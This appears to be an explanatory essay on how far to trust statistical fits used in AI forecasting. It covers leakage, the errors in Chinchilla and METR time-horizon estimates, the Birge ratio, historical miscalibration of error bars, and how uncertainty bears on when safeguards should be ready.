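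A more serious problem is *data leakage*, in which a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use, so it appears to predict better than it can. For their 2023 paper *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected published reports of leakage, which covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. This counts only known cases, so it does not show what share of all papers have the problem.

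Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the test data contained traces of the answers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

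Uneven tuning can also make progress look larger than it is. Gábor Melis and colleagues showed in 2018 that several newer language-model designs had beaten the older LSTM mainly because researchers had tuned the LSTM less carefully. When properly tuned, the LSTM outperformed them. Any estimate of algorithmic progress that compares a new design with a poorly tuned old one can contain the same error. The audit of scaling-law papers described earlier found related gaps in reporting.

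Benjamin Recht and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2019 when they built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. But the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one, and gains on the old test went with slightly larger gains on the new one. The old scores were therefore too high but still good evidence of progress. METR's individual time horizon estimates are likewise less reliable than their long-run trend.

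### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Scaling laws rest on different evidence from the psychology findings, so we can't conclude that half of them are false. The psychology findings often came from one small experiment on people who vary a great deal. Scaling laws come from dozens or hundreds of training runs in which researchers set the model size and the amount of data, and repeated runs give similar losses. Scaling laws also have no obvious equivalent of the significance filter, because nobody doubts that larger models trained on more data have a lower loss.

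Studies with many analysts are a better guide, because more data of the same kind does not remove differences in method. Porian and colleagues' corrections greatly changed the exponent for model size, but the finding that loss falls smoothly with compute still held. This matches SCORE's result that analysts agree more about the direction of an effect than about its size. Unlike Breznau's teams, however, analysts of scaling laws can run another experiment to find out which choice was right.

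Estimates of trends over time are more like the debt study. Nobody can rerun the history of AI with different companies or chips, and only a few record-setting models determine the recent slope. A few unusual observations can therefore matter as much as New Zealand's 1951 data did in that study. Five research tasks had this kind of effect on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates of algorithmic progress are even weaker, because researchers disagree about what to measure and how.

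AI trends can be tested against new data sooner than either of the failed estimates. New models appear every few months, so a wrong growth rate can become visible within a year or two, whereas a projection of economic damage in 2050 cannot be checked directly until then. But new data can only show that a forecast missed, and finding out why requires the original data and calculations. Herndon and colleagues needed a private spreadsheet, and Bearpark and colleagues needed the figures for each country. Outsiders do not have that kind of access to the training records of the largest AI models.

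## How large a discount a single fit deserves

Time horizons make it easy to see which errors in a fit matter for a date. If an AI's horizon is h and doubles every T months, it reaches a longer horizon, H, after

T × log₂(H/h) months.

METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours (h) for Claude Opus 4.6. A working month of 167 hours (H) is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 27 months if it doubles every seven. The next table gives the wait in months for other starting points. Its top and bottom rows start from the ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6.

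| Starting horizon | Working month, T = 3.6 | Working month, T = 7 | Working year (2,000 hours), T = 3.6 | Working year, T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 18 | 35 | 31 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 31 | 29 | 56 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 27 | 27 | 52 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 | 18 | 34 |

A twofold error in h moves the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time, T, moves the date by more when the threshold is more distant. If the true doubling time is seven months, using 3.6 months makes the forecast 13 months too early for a threshold of one working month and 25 months too early for a threshold of one working year.

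Errors in the starting point and the doubling time often occur together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour. A line through these two models gives a doubling time of 3.3 months and a wait of 12.7 months until the horizon reaches one working month. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 8 hours, the doubling time is four months and the wait is 17.5 months. Overestimating one model's horizon therefore brings the forecast forward by almost five months, with about two of those due to the starting point and the rest to the shorter doubling time.

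The threshold can matter more than either. Cotra points out that most projects that take people months consist of shorter pieces, so AIs that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work. She expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A threshold of 80 hours is 2.7 doublings away from 12 hours, while the ten years of work that Lifland chose for AI 2027 is 10.7 doublings away. With T at 3.6 months, the wait is 10 months for the first threshold and 39 for the second, and better measurements of current models would not narrow that gap.

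### Adding the error from the choice of method

Most published intervals cover only sampling error. If the error from analysis choices is independent of it, the variances (the squares of the standard errors) add:

σ_total² = σ_sampling² + σ_analysis²

Errors in horizon estimates multiply, so it makes sense to combine them in doublings. In METR's March 2026 note, Alexander Barry put the error from task selection at about a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling. Reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. Treating both as 95% limits gives √(1² + 0.58²) = 1.16 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. The combined interval is only slightly wider than the one from task selection alone, because squaring gives most of the weight to the larger error.

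Analysis choices matter more when the sampling error is small. In the finance study with 164 teams, differences in analysis choices added about as much error as sampling did, so the total error was about √2, or 1.4, times the ordinary standard error.

Adding variances can also count the same uncertainty twice. Four of Barry's methods put Opus 4.6's horizon between about 8 and 12 hours. After he adjusted each for errors in task lengths, the range narrowed to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement apparently arose because the methods differ in how sensitive they are to those errors, so the uncertainty from the choice of method is not independent of the uncertainty from task lengths.

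The formula also assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely, but most of Barry's alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. When most alternatives shift the estimate in the same direction, a forecaster should move the central estimate as well as widen the interval.

### The Birge ratio

When several measurements of the same quantity exist, their disagreement shows whether the stated errors are believable. Physicists have used one such test for almost a century. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, traces the practice of combining measurements of physical constants to the American physicist Raymond Birge, who began it in 1929. The Birge ratio is

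R = √[ (1/(n − 1)) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / σᵢ² ]

Here n is the number of measurements, xᵢ is one of them, σᵢ is its stated standard error, and x̄ is the average of the measurements, weighted by 1/σᵢ². If the stated errors are right, R should be close to 1. If R is larger than that, physicists multiply the error of the average by R.

Suppose one group estimates a doubling time of 4.0 ± 0.3 months and another estimates 5.2 ± 0.4. The weighted average is 4.43, with a standard error of 0.24. The first estimate is 1.44 of its own standard errors from the average and the second is 1.92, so the squares add up to 5.76. With two measurements, n − 1 is 1, and R is √5.76 = 2.4. Multiplying the standard error by R changes the combined estimate from 4.4 ± 0.2 months to 4.4 ± 0.6.

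The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2020), the standard reference for particle properties, explains that a large disagreement between experiments probably means at least one of them underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which one, the group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. This widens the interval without changing the central value. When the disagreement is very large, the group may decline to give an average.

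Two real estimates of how fast AI horizons are growing pass the test. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's doubling time since 2023 stood at about 129 days in October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of coding tasks and has a language model estimate how long they would take people, gives 4.8 months, or 146 days, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. The Birge ratio is 0.8, so this evidence gives no reason to widen either interval. The two sources agree much less well on the length of the horizons themselves, with WeirdML giving Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

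A ratio near 1 cannot reveal an error that the measurements share. Both trends follow record-setting models from the same few companies and use only tasks that a computer can check.

The Chinchilla paper shows a different weakness. Its three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and about 0.455 for the best model size, with the 80% intervals described earlier. Converting those intervals to standard errors gives a Birge ratio of about 6, so readers could have spotted a problem in 2022. But the weighted average is 0.455, because the third method, which was faulty, had by far the smallest stated error. Even after multiplying the average's error by six, the 95% interval is 0.450 to 0.459, which excludes the corrected value of 0.513.

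In *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, Trassinelli and Maxton (2024) simulated the same problem. They drew measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, then added a false measurement of 1.5 with a stated error one third the size of the others'. The ordinary weighted average was 1.166 ± 0.019. Scaling the error by the Birge ratio raised it to 0.054, but the average was still three standard errors from the true value. Their method treats each stated error as a lower bound on the true error, so a measurement can't dominate the average just because its stated error is small. It gave 1.018 ± 0.047.

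This works when most of the measurements are sound. The Particle Data Group warns that it is not unusual for the main body of data to be wrong and the outlier right, and no formula can distinguish that case from one where the outlier is wrong.

### How often error bars have been too narrow

Most AI fits have not been repeated independently, so a Birge ratio can't be calculated for them. An alternative is to check how accurate stated errors have proved elsewhere.

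*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986; reprinted 2012) looked at successive measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that between about 10% and 40% of new results were more than 2.3 standard errors from the old ones, when only 2% should have been.

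In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined standard error. The last column below, derived from his results, gives the factor by which the usual 95% range would have to grow to contain 95% of the differences.

| Measurements | More than 2 standard errors apart | More than 5 standard errors apart | Factor needed |
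|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.0 |
| Properties of stable particles | 9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.6 |

The disagreement was greatest in the last row, where many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together agreed better than those published many years apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods make results more alike. AI forecasters also read each other's work, so their agreement deserves some of the same suspicion.

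More attention does not seem to cure overconfidence. The fundamental constants are among the most carefully studied quantities in science and have some of the least reliable error bars. Grégis plots the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941, which converge, but several times the new error bar did not overlap the old one. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), successive measurements of the free neutron's lifetime got closer to the modern value, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainty.

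Forecasts have understated their uncertainty more than measurements have. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, checked official forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector. They treated each forecast's high and low values as one standard deviation either side. If the errors were normally distributed, about 5% of outcomes would fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast. Hammitt and Shlyakhter estimate that the share was almost half for energy and population forecasts, compared with about a quarter for physical measurements. If half of all outcomes miss by that much, the true spread is about three times the stated one.

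The actual record was worse, because Shlyakhter left out about 50 forecasts from each year whose errors were more than 100 times the stated range. Forecasts over shorter periods were no better calibrated. Those made in 1987 for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges.

### The record of the AI fits

The same check is possible for AI fits that researchers have since revised or re-estimated. The intervals are 95% unless the table lists another level.

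| Fit | Original value | Stated interval | Later value | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | — | about 0.50 | — |
| Exponent for model size, Chinchilla formula method | 0.455 | 0.454–0.455 (80%) | 0.513 | No |
| Irreducible loss, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.76–1.88 | 1.85 or 1.91 | Depends on the formula |
| Doubling time of training compute, OpenAI | 3.4 months | — | 5.2 months since 2020 | — |
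| Algorithmic progress, Bio Anchors | 1.3 times a year | — | 3 times a year | — |
| Doubling time of training efficiency, Ho and colleagues | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months | about 11 months | Yes |
| Doubling time of horizons since 2023, METR | 165 days | 129–211 days | 131 days | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, METR | 4.8 hours | up to 21 hours | 5.3 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, METR | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | about 8 hours, with one slope for all models | Yes |

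Six of the nine estimates have an interval that can be checked against the later value. In the last four rows, the later value falls inside the interval, between 10% and 90% of the way from the original estimate to the edge, so the interval doesn't need widening. To include the later value, the interval for the irreducible loss would need to be widened by a factor of at most 1.5. The interval for the Chinchilla exponent would need to be about 75 times as wide, even after converting it from an 80% interval to a 95% one.

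Widening the interval by any sensible factor would not cover that last case, because the interval came from the same unfinished calculation as the estimate. The 2020 law has a similar problem. When Porian and colleagues reproduced it, their statistical interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85, but the fully corrected exponent lay 22 half-widths away. A wider interval allows for ordinary differences in data and method, but not for mistakes like these.

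Taken alone, the AI record is very weak evidence for a factor of between 1 and 1.5. Even if the six cases were independent and five had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to more than 99%. In fact, three of the cases come from METR's tasks and two from the same Chinchilla training runs. The later values are also only estimates, and they often share most of their data with the originals, which makes the originals look too good. But fits that someone bothered to revise are probably worse than average, which biases the record in the other direction.

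With so little evidence available, the experience of other fields should count for more. Doubling the width of a published interval is a reasonable default for a measured trend, since it roughly matches what Bailey's results imply for physics and medicine. A forecast that also assumes the trend will continue needs a wider interval, perhaps three times the published width, as the energy forecasts did.

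Doubling the width of METR's interval for the doubling time, on a logarithmic scale, expands it from 104–158 days to 84–194 days. The central forecast for how long the time horizon takes to grow from 12 hours to a working month remains 16 months, but the range widens from 13–20 months to 10–24 months. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the starting horizon.

Shlyakhter recommends reporting such a widening factor separately and applying it only after the standard calculation, so that readers can undo it. Keeping the original interval visible also helps readers find errors. The implausibly narrow Chinchilla interval was one of the clues that exposed the mistake, and widening it in advance would have hidden that clue. Shlyakhter criticizes his own method because a default factor treats careful and careless studies alike. If a fit's data are public and several groups have repeated it,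 it deserves less widening than a fit that nobody outside a company can check.

### Errors in both directions

Discounting a single fit can lead to an earlier forecast date rather than a later one, as Cotra's forecasts show. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The best measured model at the time, Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this a little because recent progress might have been faster.

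The next month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected the estimate to 12 hours in early March. Even from 12 hours, her forecast allowed for only one more doubling in ten months. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. On 5 March, she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

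Nobody had yet measured a 24-hour horizon when she wrote this, and METR's tasks soon became too easy to score her forecast precisely. Even so, after seven weeks, new evidence had made this careful forecaster's median look badly out of date. Someone who had discounted the recent speed-up more heavily and kept to the trend since 2019 would have been further off.

Other errors in these fits also made forecasts too late. Bio Anchors assumed slow algorithmic progress, and the published Chinchilla constants put the Direct Approach's dates about two years too late. METR's regularization mistake made its forecast too early. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of an error in advance has no grounds for moving the median and should widen the range on both sides.

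### Flawed trends and unaided judgment

Some critics would go further and give these trends very little weight. Extrapolation has failed badly before. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes a study that assumed US energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. The study forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but actual use was 105. Such projections don't identify what drives the growth, so they give no warning when the drivers change. For AI, the drivers include the supply of chips, the money companies can raise and the room left for more reinforcement learning.

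But giving a trend less weight means giving more to something else, usually expert judgment, which also has a poor record. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when experts and lay people gave ranges meant to contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth fell outside in 20% to 45% of cases. If the errors are roughly normal, those ranges were too narrow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite having strong reasons to be accurate.

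Direct comparisons tend to favour simple extrapolation over expert judgment. In Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, simple rules that extended past trends predicted better than the experts. The evidence from AI is similar but more anecdotal. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest training run to grow much more slowly than it did. In Bio Anchors, Cotra made her estimate of algorithmic progress worse by using her judgment to lower a measured rate that was already too low. But her small upward adjustment in January 2026 was in the right direction.

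Suppose a trend predicts a date with a standard error of 3 months, and a panel of experts predicts one with a standard error of 6 months. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the trend 80% of the weight. Doubling only the trend's error cuts that to 50%. Arguments for heavy discounting usually leave out the same adjustment to the experts' error, which their record suggests should also double. Doubling both errors returns the trend's weight to 80%.

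Forecasters show better judgment when they get fast feedback. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters are well calibrated because they make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. AI forecasters get similar feedback on predictions of test scores over the next few months, but not on predictions of when a whole profession will first be automated. A forecast one or two doublings ahead should therefore rely mainly on the trend, with a wider interval. At ten doublings, most of the uncertainty is about where the threshold lies and whether the trend continues, so the fit deserves much less weight.

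### Whether more uncertainty means more precaution

Suppose a government has to choose when a safeguard should be ready. Every month that it is ready too early costs a, and every month that it is late costs b. Delaying the safeguard by a month saves a if the danger arrives later than that, and costs b if the danger has already arrived. The two balance when

probability that the danger arrives first = a / (a + b).

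If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the government should aim for the date by which there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived. The table applies this rule to the 16-month forecast above, first with METR's interval and then with the doubled one.

| Cost of a late month | Ready after, original interval | Ready after, doubled interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times that of an early month | 14 months | 12 months |
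| The same as an early month | 16 months | 16 months |
| A ninth of that of an early month | 18 months | 21 months |

Greater uncertainty is a reason to act earlier in the first row and later in the last, even though the central forecast is the same in every row. Keeping logs of AI research does little harm if it starts a year too soon, so it belongs near the top. Stopping all large training runs is very disruptive, so it belongs there only if acting too late would be much more harmful.

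For catastrophes, the shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. In Shlyakhter's example, a model predicted a sea-level rise of 33 ± 32 cm by 2050. The chance of a rise above 150 cm was about five in a million if errors were normally distributed, but 1.8%, about 3,400 times higher, if they had the longer tails he found in the record of physical measurements. A planner who considers only the most likely date of a dangerous AI ability would miss a difference like this.

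A government can also postpone the decision and pay for better evidence. More uncertainty often makes that evidence more valuable, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that it need not. In their examples, an unknown quantity x is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s, and one of the available options always pays 0. If the other option pays 1 − x, the value of learning x before choosing is

s/4 + 1/(4s) − 1/2,

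which rises from 0.13 to 0.56 as s goes from 2 to 4. If the other option pays 1 − x², the value is 2/(3s) for any s above about 1.7, and it falls from 0.33 to 0.17. This option pays off only when x is close to zero, and the wider the range, the less likely research is to find it there. A pause in AI development that a treaty has fixed for one particular half-year works in the same way. The less anyone knows about when the danger will come, the smaller the chance that further study will show the pause to be well timed.
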